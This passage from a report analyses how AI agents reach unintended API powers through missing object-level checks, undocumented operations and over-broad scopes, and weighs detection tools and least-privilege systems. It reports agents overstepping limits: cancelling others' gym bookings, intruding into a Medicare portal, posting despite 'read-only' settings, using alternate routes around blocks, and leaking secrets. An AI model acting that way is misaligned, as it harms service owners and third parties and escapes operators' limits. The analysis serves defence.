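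Oliver Smith, who reported Aikido's results, suggests two further mechanisms. Safeguards may react strongly when a user openly asks for something harmful but too weakly when an innocent request leads to harm indirectly. Alternatively, a model may stop taking the ethical context into account over a long series of tool calls. Aikido's own data cast some doubt on the second suggestion, because five of the nine bypasses came after just the first user message. However, an agent can make many tool calls in answer to one message.

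Of these explanations, training that rewards results, combined with pressure to finish, accounts for the most cases, including the probing of data sites, which involved neither an exercise nor an ambiguous request. Unclear limits explain more of the AISI runs, and the habit of testing fits the cancelled bookings best. This ranking is tentative because most of the evidence comes from incidents with several causes at once.

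Researchers could easily separate these possible causes in Aikido's gym by varying one thing at a time: whether the request mentions the API, whether the booking window is stated as a firm rule or left unmentioned, whether an ordinary booking succeeds, and whether extended thinking is on. If stating the rule plainly removed most of the bypasses, unclear limits would look like the main cause. If bypasses became common only after a failed booking, pressure would look like the main cause. Running a few hundred conversations for each condition would also give much narrower confidence intervals.

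### Rare behaviour in many runs

Suppose that careful training makes such behaviour rare. The chance that a single run ends in unintended access depends on how often an agent meets a usable gap and how often it then uses it. If it meets one in 1 of every 100 runs and uses it 1 time in 10, the rate is

1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000 runs

If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in n runs at a rate of p per run is

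1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 1,000, the results are as follows.

| Runs | Chance of at least one case | Expected number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 122 | 11% | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5 |

A company whose staff start 5,000 agent runs should therefore expect about five cases, even though an employee watching a single run will almost certainly see nothing unusual. The table also shows that a trial of ten conversations, the size of Aikido's, would miss a behaviour this rare 99% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a case.

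Real runs are not fully independent. Many agents may use the same model and visit the same site, so if one is inclined to exploit a flaw, the others will be too. For the same average rate, cases will therefore cluster more than they would if runs were independent, and periods with no cases will be more likely. The swarms of agents behind Transluce's records may be an example.

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while searching the records of billions of its past agent runs. Information Age reports that the records amount to around 50 petabytes. OpenAI is searching them with its own models and about 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. By October 2026, it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents had acted in ways nobody intended.

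A count of organisations is not enough to calculate the rate of incidents per run, because many agents may have visited the same organisation, the notices cover several kinds of incident, and the review may have missed cases or still be finding them. Even a very low rate could produce many notices. If one run in 10 million led to an incident, a billion runs would produce about 100 incidents.

So few cases among so many runs are hard to find, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Medicare intrusion shows. At the Australian parliamentary hearing in October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had looked for unauthorised interaction with Australian government systems and found none. How reassuring that is depends on whether Anthropic's search was as thorough as OpenAI's, which outsiders cannot judge.

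The risk to a server's owner depends on the total number of runs by all operators' agents. The gym's booking system receives requests from the agents of every member who uses one, and these agents are built on different models and given different instructions. Each member may see a risk of 1 in 1,000 as negligible, but the gym faces the combined risk from all their agents because its system doesn't have the necessary check on cancellations.

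## Why documentation and access reviews miss these operations

The gym's owner could have found the missing check on cancellations before any member's agent did. To find out what callers can do, owners usually read the API's documentation and a list of who holds which role. Both record what the owner believes or intends, and the server can behave differently.

### How documentation comes to differ from the server

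When developers write an OpenAPI file by hand, they must also update it every time they change the code. If they forget, the server still runs and its tests still pass, so nothing draws attention to the gap. *OpenAI for OpenAPI* (2026) cites research showing that developers struggle to write and maintain these files, which leaves many incomplete or missing.

Many teams generate the file from the code instead. According to *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023), Neumann and colleagues examined 500 APIs in 2021 and found that almost half had files generated this way. Common generators depend on annotations, which are notes developers attach to each operation's code. If the developer who wrote the library's waiveFine left out its annotation, the generator could produce a tidy file that omits the operation.

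Owners also tailor documentation to its readers. The library, for example, leaves reorderHolds out of the members' version, so a reviewer who starts from that version has an incomplete list.

Old operations can also keep working after a new release. *You Can REST Now* (2024) describes a tool that uses a language model to guess requests and sends them to live APIs. On the species database of the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), it found three undocumented routes that returned data. A GBIF analyst confirmed that the routes were deprecated but still worked.

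Agents also often rely on the tool descriptions that MCP servers provide as documentation. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 MCP servers in the public registry. The registry keeps versions of a server's description, packages and addresses, but not of its tool definitions. If a tool gains new functions after an operator approves it, the operator cannot learn this from the registry.

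An API owner's OpenAPI file and official documentation can disagree. *From REST to MCP* (2025), which covers software that turns OpenAPI files into tools for agents, adds a step that compares the two. The step looks for faults such as OpenAPI files that declare no security scheme.

### How large the difference is

*LRASGen* (2025) gives the clearest count of undocumented operations, based on 20 open-source APIs written in Java, Python and C#. Language models listed the operations in the source code, and the researchers checked the results against a reference list they had built from the code and the developers' own files. Of the 1,308 operations the models listed, 234 (17.9%) were missing from the developers' files. The models listed seven operations by mistake, and if all seven were among the 234, the share would fall to 17.4%.

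CatWatch, a service that reports statistics on software projects, had 14 operations in its code, but its documentation file listed only six. Developers had marked four of the eight missing operations as deprecated, but not the other four.

The study included only actively maintained projects whose developers supplied a complete OpenAPI file, so neglected APIs may well have larger gaps. But it compared files with source code, not with running servers. An owner can switch off an operation that is still in the code, and an old host can still run one that developers have deleted.

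*Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness* (2026) reports that Ed-douibi and colleagues took 91 public OpenAPI files and called the live APIs with a client that followed each file correctly. Errors occurred for 40% of the files. Some came from the file and others from the server, and many involved replies in an unexpected format or missing or wrong constraints on values. The client called only listed operations, so the 40% covers errors in documented operations and does not show how many operations are undocumented.

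*Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* tested running servers for undocumented operations. Its tool, EvoMaster, queried each server for the methods supported at every documented address, then called those missing from the documentation. It raised about 96 alarms across 36 APIs. The researchers manually investigated two APIs that accounted for 33 of the alarms and found no hidden operations. The servers had listed methods they did not support and rejected calls to them with the wrong status code.

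None of these studies measured the share of a deployed server's operations that its documentation omits. The best available estimate is that well-kept open-source projects leave out about one operation in six. Correcting every documentation file would still leave flaws like the one in cancelHold, an operation that is already documented.

### Twenty-one cells and forty-eight tests

In an access review, a manager or system owner checks whether each account holder still needs their role. A more careful reviewer also checks what each role may do. These reviews can catch problems such as a librarian who left last year but still has staff rights. However, the reviewer is reading records of permissions, whereas a behavioural test sends a request with a particular role's token and compares the result with what the owner intended.

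The library has three roles (member, librarian and administrator) and seven documented operations. A reviewer can make a grid of 3 × 7 = 21 cells and record in each whether that role may use that operation. Even if all 21 answers are correct, the grid will not include any of the three powers that members have by mistake.

| Members' unintended power | Why the grid misses it | Test that would reveal it |
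|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a stranger's hold | Members may use cancelHold, so "yes" is correct, and the cell has no place for whose hold it is | One member cancels another's hold |
| Waiving fines | waiveFine is undocumented, so it has no column | A member waives a fine |
| Exporting the membership list | exportMembers has no column either, and it runs on an old host | A member calls exportMembers on that host |

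Adding columns for the three undocumented operations would give 30 cells but would not solve the problem. The reviewer would write "no" for members and waiveFine because that is the library's policy, but the server would still waive fines for them. Similarly, in the Amazon Quick case, the settings denied access to chat agents, but the server still answered.

Tests of all ten operations have to take ownership into account. Six of them act on a record that belongs to one member: viewLoan, cancelHold, renewLoan, updateContact, payFine and waiveFine. A tester tries each of these on the caller's own record and on somebody else's, which makes 12 tests. The other four operations need one test each. For three roles, the total is

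3 × (4 + 12) = 48 tests

*AuthProbe* (2026), which describes a testing tool for recruitment APIs, notes that a tester needs at least two identities to show that one can reach the other's data. The library's tester needs four accounts, one for each of the three roles and one for a second member whose records the others try to use. The librarian's and administrator's accounts also need their own loans, holds and fines.

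Someone must also decide in advance what the correct result of each test is. For example, a librarian should be able to waive a stranger's fine, but a member should not. These expectations are part of the intended set, which the library may never have written down.

The 48 tests are a minimum. They include one attempt per role to place a hold, but a thorough tester would also try to place one in another member's name. They would not catch a missing limit on renewals unless the tester renewed the same loan three times. If the tester sends all 48 to the current host, they will miss exportMembers on the old one. Covering both hosts takes 96 tests.

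Larger systems need many more tests. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a detection tool on applications with a median of 220 routes. Testing each route twice for each of three roles would take up to 1,320 tests, many of which change or delete data and so need a separate copy of the system. Developers are likely to want to automate this work, but *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (2025) notes that most automated API tests verify that functions work and do not look for missing object-level checks.

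### Why a wrongly allowed request looks normal

Security scanners are much better at finding some flaws than others. EvoMaster tests for SQL injection by adding a five-second delay command to a request. If a reply that normally takes under two seconds now takes more than five, the database probably ran the command. This test works whatever the application is for, because no application should let callers inject database commands.

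When a member cancels a stranger's hold, the server returns the same 200 status code as when she cancels her own, so a scanner has no delay or error to detect. Software testers call this the oracle problem. If a program does not crash, a tester needs another way to know whether its output is correct.

A general rule against using other people's records would produce many false alarms. Forum moderators delete other users' posts, parents share access to a child's records, and librarians cancel holds for members. Duarte and colleagues give the example of code that returns any invoice to any logged-in user. This is a flaw if each invoice belongs to one account, but correct if the application's invoices are shared documents.

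EvoMaster looks for missing authorization checks by testing for inconsistent permissions. If a server forbids a user to delete a record but lets them overwrite it, a developer has probably forgotten a check. The test found no missing checks in the 36 APIs, although only 15 of them required authentication. It also found none in eight APIs deliberately built to be vulnerable. In an earlier study, the same researchers found one missing check in those eight after excluding operations that changed the tester's own login details.

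If cancelling is the only change that the library's server offers at a hold's address, EvoMaster would have no refusal to compare with the successful cancellation, so the approach would not work.

Status codes can also lead a scanner to report a flaw that isn't there. EvoMaster appeared to find a serious flaw in a Norwegian child benefit system, which refused one user with a 403 but answered an anonymous caller with a 200. The text of the 200 reply said, in Norwegian, that the request had failed. AuthProbe reduces such errors by comparing the content of a reply with the record, but it covers only operations that read data. For an operation that changes data, such as a cancellation, a tester has to check whether the hold still exists.

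### Error rates of automated detection

Some recent tools use a language model to infer the owner's intent from source code. ABSENTIA, a tool by Duarte and colleagues, lists an application's routes and then gives an agent one route at a time. The agent writes down what the route should guarantee, for example that only an invoice's owner can read it, and tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee.

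ABSENTIA was tested on 30 publicly disclosed flaws in 25 open-source projects, using the code before and after each repair. It found 19 of the flaws and correctly stopped reporting 17 of them after the repair. CodeQL and Semgrep, two scanners that apply rules written in advance, found none of the 30. Semgrep produced 6,398 findings, but only 66 concerned the right file or route.

An agent using the same model with only a general instruction to audit the code found three of the 30. It was allowed 200 turns but stopped after 59 on average, usually because it declared itself finished. Having the model work through a list of routes therefore made a large difference.

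ABSENTIA still produces many doubtful reports. A separate language model confirmed 51% of its findings, so a human reviewer might spend about half their time on false alarms. Results also vary between runs. When Duarte and colleagues repeated the test five times on eight smaller cases, each run found 68% of the flaws on average, but only 50% turned up in all five.

A language model can also accept a check that looks right but protects nothing. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, found an example in a business intelligence platform that let users revoke their access tokens. Before deleting a token, the code checked whether the caller had permission to delete it. But the check always treated the caller as the token's owner, so any user who knew the identifier of someone else's token could delete it. The library would make the same mistake if it checked whether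 Anna may cancel her own hold and then cancelled Ben's.

FLINT, a tool by Yang and colleagues, uses a language model to flag suspicious operations, but only a separate program that traces values through the code can clear them. They compared FLINT with other tools on 69 endpoints, each in a flawed and a repaired version.

| Tool | Flawed versions reported | Repaired versions still reported |
|---|---|---|
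| CodeQL | 0% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% |

The percentages are averages across 35 projects, except CodeQL's, which leave out the projects written in Go. Claude Code and Codex CLI are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both ran on the same DeepSeek model as FLINT. Both did better than FLINT on these figures. FLINT was better at identifying the exact faulty access in 41 other flawed endpoints, with 28 correct against 21 and 23 for the other two. But Yang and colleagues found those flaws themselves and ran FLINT on the same sets while developing it, so its advantage may be smaller on new code.

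The coding agents' high detection rates apply when somebody tells them which endpoint to examine. Owners can name only the endpoints on their list, so a forgotten host can still be missed however good the agents are.

False alarms also add up because most operations are sound. Suppose an application has 220 operations, five of them flawed, and Claude Code performs as it did in the comparison:

correct reports = 5 × 0.919 ≈ 4.6

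false alarms = 215 × 0.123 ≈ 26

Only about 15% of the reports would be correct. This is a rough illustration, because recently repaired code may be harder to judge than ordinary code, and an application with more flaws would have a higher share of correct reports. A reviewer might still accept checking 31 reports instead of reading 220 operations, but somebody who knows what the owner intended has to judge each report.

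Inferring intent also requires some trace of it in the code. If the library's limit of two renewals exists only in the website's "Renew" button, a tool that reads the server's code cannot find the limit.

### Are these just old failures?

None of these failures is new. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026) points out that missing object-level checks have topped OWASP's list of API risks since the first edition in 2019. The fix is often a single line of code. AT&T's server had this flaw in 2010. A gym could have protected itself from Bird's agent by testing its cancel operation with two accounts, which requires no knowledge of AI.

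Developers who know the remedy still leave gaps. Yang and colleagues found 112 previously unknown flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications and confirmed each with a working exploit on their own copy. Most of the flawed operations did check something, such as the caller's role, but not what they needed to check. The hard part is finding which of several hundred operations lacks the right check.

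*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) reports that missing authorization (CWE-862) increased by 56% from 2024 to 2025 and rose from ninth to fourth place in MITRE's ranking of software weaknesses. Part of the increase may be due to people searching harder for these flaws.

Agents change who sends the unexpected request. The library's own app never requests another member's hold, but an agent working for an honest member may do so because its first attempt failed. The request then arrives with a valid token from a member in good standing.

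A long record without incidents is also little reassurance if every caller used the app. Hardly anyone would have sent the server other requests, so the record shows almost nothing about which of those requests the server would refuse.

The recorded cases do not give a rate, so how much the risk has risen is unknown. A bank that already treats every caller as a possible attacker may need to change little. Gyms, libraries and other small services need to change more if their owners have relied, often without realising it, on customers using only the buttons they were given.

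## Why least privilege does not close the gap

An owner who cannot find every missing check can still try to limit what each agent can do. Security engineers usually do this by applying least privilege.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wrote that its main benefit is to limit the damage from an accident or error.

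Least privilege depends on two of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults mean that nobody has access until a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this default because designers of a large system will always overlook some objects. They also thought its mistakes were easier to notice, because a faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse someone, and people detect that quickly. If a rule for excluding people is faulty, it tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

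Least privilege therefore assumes that somebody has listed the rights and that the system enforces the list. The person who sets up an agent usually sees only a description of a grant, such as the name of a scope and the operations under it. To follow the principle, they pick the smallest grant *g* whose description covers everything in the needed set:

needed ⊆ described(*g*)

The agent, however, gets whatever the server will do for a caller who holds *g*:

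unintended = permitted(*g*) − intended

A smaller description reduces the unintended capability only if the server enforces it.

### Renewing two loans

Suppose the library adds scopes to its API. A member asks her agent to renew two loans and gives it the loan numbers. The narrowest scope that covers renewals is loans:write, so she gives the agent a token with only that scope.

| Operation | Scope | With her full token | With loans:write only |
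|---|---|---|---|
| searchCatalogue | none needed | works | works |
| viewLoan | loans:read | own loans | refused |
| placeHold | loans:write | for herself | for herself |
| cancelHold | loans:write | any member's hold | any member's hold |
| renewLoan | loans:write | own loans | own loans |
| updateContact | account:write | own details | refused |
| payFine | account:write | own fines | refused |
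| waiveFine | loans:write | works | works |
| reorderHolds | staff only | refused | refused |
| exportMembers | none checked on the old host | works | works |

The narrower token stops the agent from viewing loans, changing contact details and paying fines, all of which the library intends its members to be able to do. The agent can still cancel a stranger's hold, waive fines and export the membership list.

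The member chose the correct scope, but she could not grant renewLoan without also granting cancelHold, because the two share a scope. The developer who wrote waiveFine had to put it in some scope, and put it with the loan functions because a fine belongs to a loan. The old host predates the scopes and checks only that a token is valid, not which scopes it carries.

The library could add a narrower scope, loans:renew. If the server enforced it, this agent could no longer cancel holds or waive fines, though it could still export the membership list from the old host. But if another member asked her agent to cancel a hold, that agent would need a scope that includes cancelHold. It could then cancel anyone's hold, because the server still wouldn't check who owns it.

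### Scopes are wider than tasks

Many web services let outside programs act for a user through OAuth, a standard under which the user approves a set of scopes and the program receives a token instead of the user's password. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that scopes limit what the program may do on the user's behalf, but the server that holds the data still makes the authorization decision.

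A scope names a kind of action but not its details. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send $100 to Bob. The bank can ask her to let the agent make transfers, but the scope does not specify the amount she approved or the recipient.

They argue that adding more scopes would not solve this, because there are too many combinations of amount and recipient. Some values also cannot be known until the agent is running, such as the amount when a user asks it to transfer a quarter of her balance.

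*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measures how broad real scopes are, using the tables that Google publishes for 517 APIs and Microsoft publishes for Graph, its API for workplace services. Listing a user's Google Analytics accounts takes one method, but the narrowest scope that allows it covers 73 methods.

Sometimes there is no single narrowest scope. To read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, an agent can use either a scope that covers 286 methods in 10 services and allows it to change data, or a read-only scope that covers 565 methods in 27 services. Neither scope contains the other, so least privilege does not determine which to choose. Xu found no unique smallest grant for about 30% to 33% of tasks on Graph and 3.2% of Google tasks built around one resource. These tasks come from the structure of the tables, so the rates do not measure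 how often working agents face the problem.

Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4 for how much power it gives, but grants with the same rating can differ greatly in how many endpoints they reach. For example, two grants that each allow listing and creating the permissions that apps hold are both rated 4, but one reaches 355 endpoints and the other reaches 11.

Language models choose fairly well when they are shown the options. In Xu's test, six frontier models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1%, however, another option was at least as good on all four measures of risk. Agents seem less careful when they choose tools during a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

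### Agents that borrow a person's rights

Many agents are never given permissions of their own. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, point out that local agents such as OpenClaw, which Bird used at his gym, run with the full privileges of the user who starts them. Such an agent can use that person's files, browser and stored passwords, and it has no internal boundary to contain a fault in one part of the program.

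According to Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, business agents typically get a fixed set of credentials that covers every tool their role might need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces this practice to the way companies manage employee access. Companies could not issue employees new rights for every task, so they settled for assigning rights by role.

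Most of these rights go unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs for building and testing software, had more rights than they needed. According to the paper, excess rights persist because their holders rarely use them. An agent that takes over such an account also gets the unused rights and may try them when its first attempt fails.

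TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case showing that an agent's borrowed access rights can exceed what its task requires, even when no one bypasses a restriction. The security company NordLayer observed a coding assistant that an engineer had asked to review software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a settings file for one access token, but the file also held production passwords and a token for the company's human resources system. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time.

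When the file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share), which included more passwords. It needed one token but had access to everything stored with it.

### New and forgotten operations

Developers who add an operation have to decide which scope covers it. Reusing an existing scope is convenient, because apps that already hold it can use the new operation without asking users for a new approval. But it also expands what users have already approved. If a library member approves loans:write in March and the library adds waiveFine to that scope in June, her agent can then waive fines, which she never approved.

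This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, as was Amazon Quick's earlier practice of releasing new AI capabilities to everyone.

Operations can also fall outside every scope, as exportMembers does. Of the 23,852 Google methods in Xu's data, 249 list no scope. Some of these may serve public data or rely on another kind of check, but someone who reviewed access by going through the scopes would not find them.

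*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that schemes for limiting an agent to its task govern actions that already exist. A permitted call may then return something new without any record of what authority it carries. For example, an agent allowed to create access keys could end up with a key that no rule covers.

### A second route to the same data

Saltzer and Schroeder ask how to find out whether a user called O'Hara could get access to a particular file. One has to check whether he is on the file's list of authorized users, whether he can change that list, and whether he can change who may change it. On the web, one must also check every other host, connection and token that leads to the same data.

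TechRadar describes a second case from NordLayer that involved such a route. An employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve information from the company's internal pages on Confluence, a documentation platform. The assistant's MCP connection appeared to block access. The employee asked whether an API token would give it access instead, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

The employee suggested the route, so the case does not show that an agent would look for one unprompted. A personal token usually has the same permissions as the person who creates it, so the employee could probably have read the pages anyway. If the company meant to keep AI away from those pages, it restricted only one of the ways to reach them. But if it simply had not set up the connection to include them, the assistant may not have crossed any limit the company cared about.

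Some alternative routes require no access rights. The agents blocked by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's firewall fetched the same public file from a pre-production server. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent had no account, so there were no account permissions to restrict. It used the portal's own rights, and the portal probably acted as a confused deputy.

### What "read-only" means on the web

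Financial Express reports that OpenAI agents under "read-only" settings could still post to DseWiki, an open wiki for programmers. Because an open wiki lets visitors edit its pages, the agents exceeded OpenAI's limit rather than the wiki's.

The server that receives a request determines whether the request only reads data. An HTTP method is safe if it is defined as essentially read-only, meaning that a client using it is not requesting a change on the server. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* lists GET, HEAD and OPTIONS as safe but adds that servers can still change their own state when they respond, for example by keeping logs.

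A method labeled safe is therefore safe only if the receiving site's developers write code that makes it so. If the library's developers had made renewals available through GET, an agent limited to GET requests could renew loans. Software that checked only the method would record the renewal as a read.

Blocking POST requests would also prevent some reading, because sites often use POST for long or complicated searches. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposes a safe method for these searches. Its comparison of the methods lists GET and QUERY as safe, but the entry for whether POST is safe is "potentially no". Someone who sees a POST request to an unfamiliar site cannot tell from the method whether the request will change anything.

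A read-only setting on the agent's side thus relies partly on assumptions about how other people's servers behave. The site can enforce the limit more reliably by refusing changes from callers who have only read permission.

### Narrowing rights to one task

Several research groups want to replace standing permissions with permissions for a single task. This suits agents better than employees because agents' tasks arrive as text. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task.

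*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools. A language model reads the task and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and what values it may enter. For the library task, a rule could allow renewLoan only for the two loan numbers. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In Progent, the model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. Progent applies narrower rules automatically, but wider ones need approval.

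Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. The agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as before. In these runs, the researchers automatically approved every change that widened the rules, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

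Progent does not cover agents that click through a graphical interface, and one way of installing it misses tools built into the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argued that the guarantees of an earlier version of Progent depend heavily on correct and complete rules. This objection still applies because the solver can check whether a rule is broader than the previous one, but not whether the task requires it.

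*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) uses the scopes that services already have. It calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers the agent's plan and asks the user to approve any new ones. It also keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and forwards only permitted calls. The calculation showed that six connectors in real products had more permissions than they needed. Language models were less reliable at the same task. Proprietary models reached 70% to 83% of the best possible result, and open-source models reached 20% to 34%.

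MiniScope's guarantee holds only for services whose tools do what their specifications state, and it does not distinguish between calls within one scope. MiniScope also relies heavily on users' approval. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the kind of user. A library member asked to approve `loans:write` would see no sign that it included waiving fines.

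Sharma and colleagues move the check to the service in a system called PAuth. Each server reads the user's task, works out which call to expect, and compares the agent's request with it. Servers sign the values they return so other servers can trust them. If the task is to pay a quarter of a balance and the first bank reports a balance of $400, the second bank accepts a payment of $100 but not $101. In its test, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls.

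PAuth needs an unambiguous task, a known list of tools, and participating servers that can run a language model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that tasks can be ambiguous and a manipulated prompt might request more than the user intended. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, because even a clear request to send $100 to Bob now requires a scope that covers all transfers. They are right about scopes, but a server that derives its limits from the task still has to handle requests like Bird's question about moving up a waiting list.

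Nobody has tried these systems on a server like the library's. The table shows what their designs imply, assuming the agent can reach the library only through tools that the system recognizes.

| System | What it must know in advance | Cancelling a stranger's hold | Waiving a fine | Exporting members from the old host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | the task and the agent's tools | blocked | blocked | blocked |
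| MiniScope | the agent's plan and the scope of each tool | allowed | allowed if it is one of the tools | blocked unless it is one of the tools |
| PAuth | the task, the tools and a server that takes part | blocked | blocked | allowed if the old host does not take part and accepts the agent's token |

MiniScope blocks the export because the agent never holds the token; the narrow scope does not help. If the agent also has a terminal and a saved password, it can bypass MiniScope. Progent would then have to check the text of a command, which is much harder than checking a tool name and a loan number.

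Progent and MiniScope also protect only the people who install them. They could stop one member's agent from cancelling a stranger's hold, but the library would still accept the same request from another member's agent that runs without them.

An agent's response to a refusal also matters. When Progent blocks a tool call, its default message tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and continue the task. This helps with legitimate work, but it also encourages agents to look for other routes around the block, as some have done after errors. That could do a lot of harm if Progent leaves a route unguarded, but little otherwise.

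Other designs avoid having a model interpret the task while the agent is running. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets an upper limit on a coding agent's rights before the agent reads any project files or tool output, so instructions planted there cannot raise it. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the researchers listed the permitted actions and records for each task, and the service checked both before acting. This can be precise, but someone has to prepare every task by hand.

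*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three common toolkits for building agents and criticizes their defaults for treating access to a tool as permission for every call. A developer who gives an agent a payment tool may therefore have set no limit on how much the agent can spend. The paper proposes ScopeGate, which checks every call and refuses any that is not authorized.

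It is hard to say which of these systems works best because each has its own tests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria, and recommends measuring wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Most of the attacks in these tests came from outsiders trying to misuse the agent. A fixed rule blocks a call whatever the reason for it, so it would also have stopped an agent that acted on its own initiative, as Bird's did, but the success rates in these tests may not apply to such agents.

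### What least privilege still does

Least privilege does limit damage when it divides a user's rights into separate scopes and servers enforce them. The library member is entitled to change her address and pay fines with her money, but her agent can do neither with a loans:write token. An attacker who took control of the agent couldn't either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's rights to its current task so that misbehaving or compromised agents have less impact.

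There is some evidence that least privilege works in practice. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people add to agents, and confirmed that 6,590 took actions beyond the user's task. Restricting those skills cut these actions by 88.56%, while legitimate tasks still succeeded.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles worked best as warnings, not as absolute rules. A token with far more rights than its task needs is a good reason to examine a design more closely. A narrow token is weaker evidence that the design is safe, because the server may not enforce the token's limits.

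Noyan makes the stronger claim that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however cleverly it reasons. This is true of any operation that really requires the credential. The library rejects calls to reorderHolds without a librarian's token, so a librarian who wants her own novels renewed should give her agent an ordinary member's token. The agent then cannot move anyone up the queue, but it can still export the membership list from the old host.

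## What the owner of an API can do

A member can give her agent a narrower token, but only the library can stop its server from cancelling strangers' holds. Most of the advice the library needs predates AI agents. OWASP publishes guides for developers. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other US and Australian agencies, gives advice on missing object-level checks. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) sets out NIST's recommendations.

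NIST's guidelines, updated in March 2026, cover AI agents mainly as services a company offers, with little on agents as callers. This gap is smaller than it seems because, as TechRepublic notes, weaknesses like those in the simulated gym are conventional, whether the caller is a person, a script or an agent.

The table lists six measures, roughly in order of effect. Each is described as if the library adopted it alone and applied it only to the host its website uses today, unless the table mentions the old host.

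| Measure | Cancelling a stranger's hold | Waiving a fine | Exporting members from the old host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse by default | remains | removed | remains |
| Shared check of role and record | removed | removed | remains |
| Inventory and retirement | remains | found, but remains until someone adds a rule | removed |
| Few rights and listed inputs for public functions | remains | remains | remains |
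| Tests that must fail | found | found | found if the tests cover the old host |
| Reversible actions and monitoring | staff can undo it | staff can undo it | nobody can undo it |

### Refuse by default

Under default refusal, the server refuses any operation that has no explicit rule. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends this because developers make mistakes, especially when access requirements are complex, and should not count on having a rule for every possible request.

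Nobody at the library wrote a rule for waiveFine, so under the new default the server refuses it to everyone, including librarians. A librarian complains the same morning, a developer adds a rule that allows staff to use it, and members no longer can. Staff discover the mistake because it locks somebody out, which is the advantage Saltzer and Schroeder saw in such defaults.

OWASP's *C7* (2018) extends the principle by advising owners to keep new features closed to all users until someone configures them, and to refuse a request if the check itself produces an error. It also advises denying all access if an application cannot read its security settings. One damaged file could then stop the whole service, which would be more serious for a hospital than for a library.

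Most of the disruption comes from changing the default on an existing system. The library's catalogue search may have no rule because everyone is allowed to use it, so the new default would block searches from the first day. The owner can avoid much of this by first logging the requests that the new default would refuse and writing the missing rules. A few weeks of logs could still miss an operation that staff use once a year.

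Default refusal doesn't help when a function already has a rule that allows too much. The obvious rule for cancelHold, that members may use it, lets them cancel anyone's hold. Similarly, if the library accepts the loans:write scope as sufficient for waiveFine, the default doesn't apply. A change to the current host also doesn't affect exportMembers, because the old host runs old software.

### One shared check of role and record

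At present, every operation in the library's code has to contain its own checks, and a developer can forget one. OWASP recommends a single site-wide component instead. Web frameworks such as Django and Spring already have a place for code that runs before every operation. The library could use it like this, with four of its rules shown:

```
rules:
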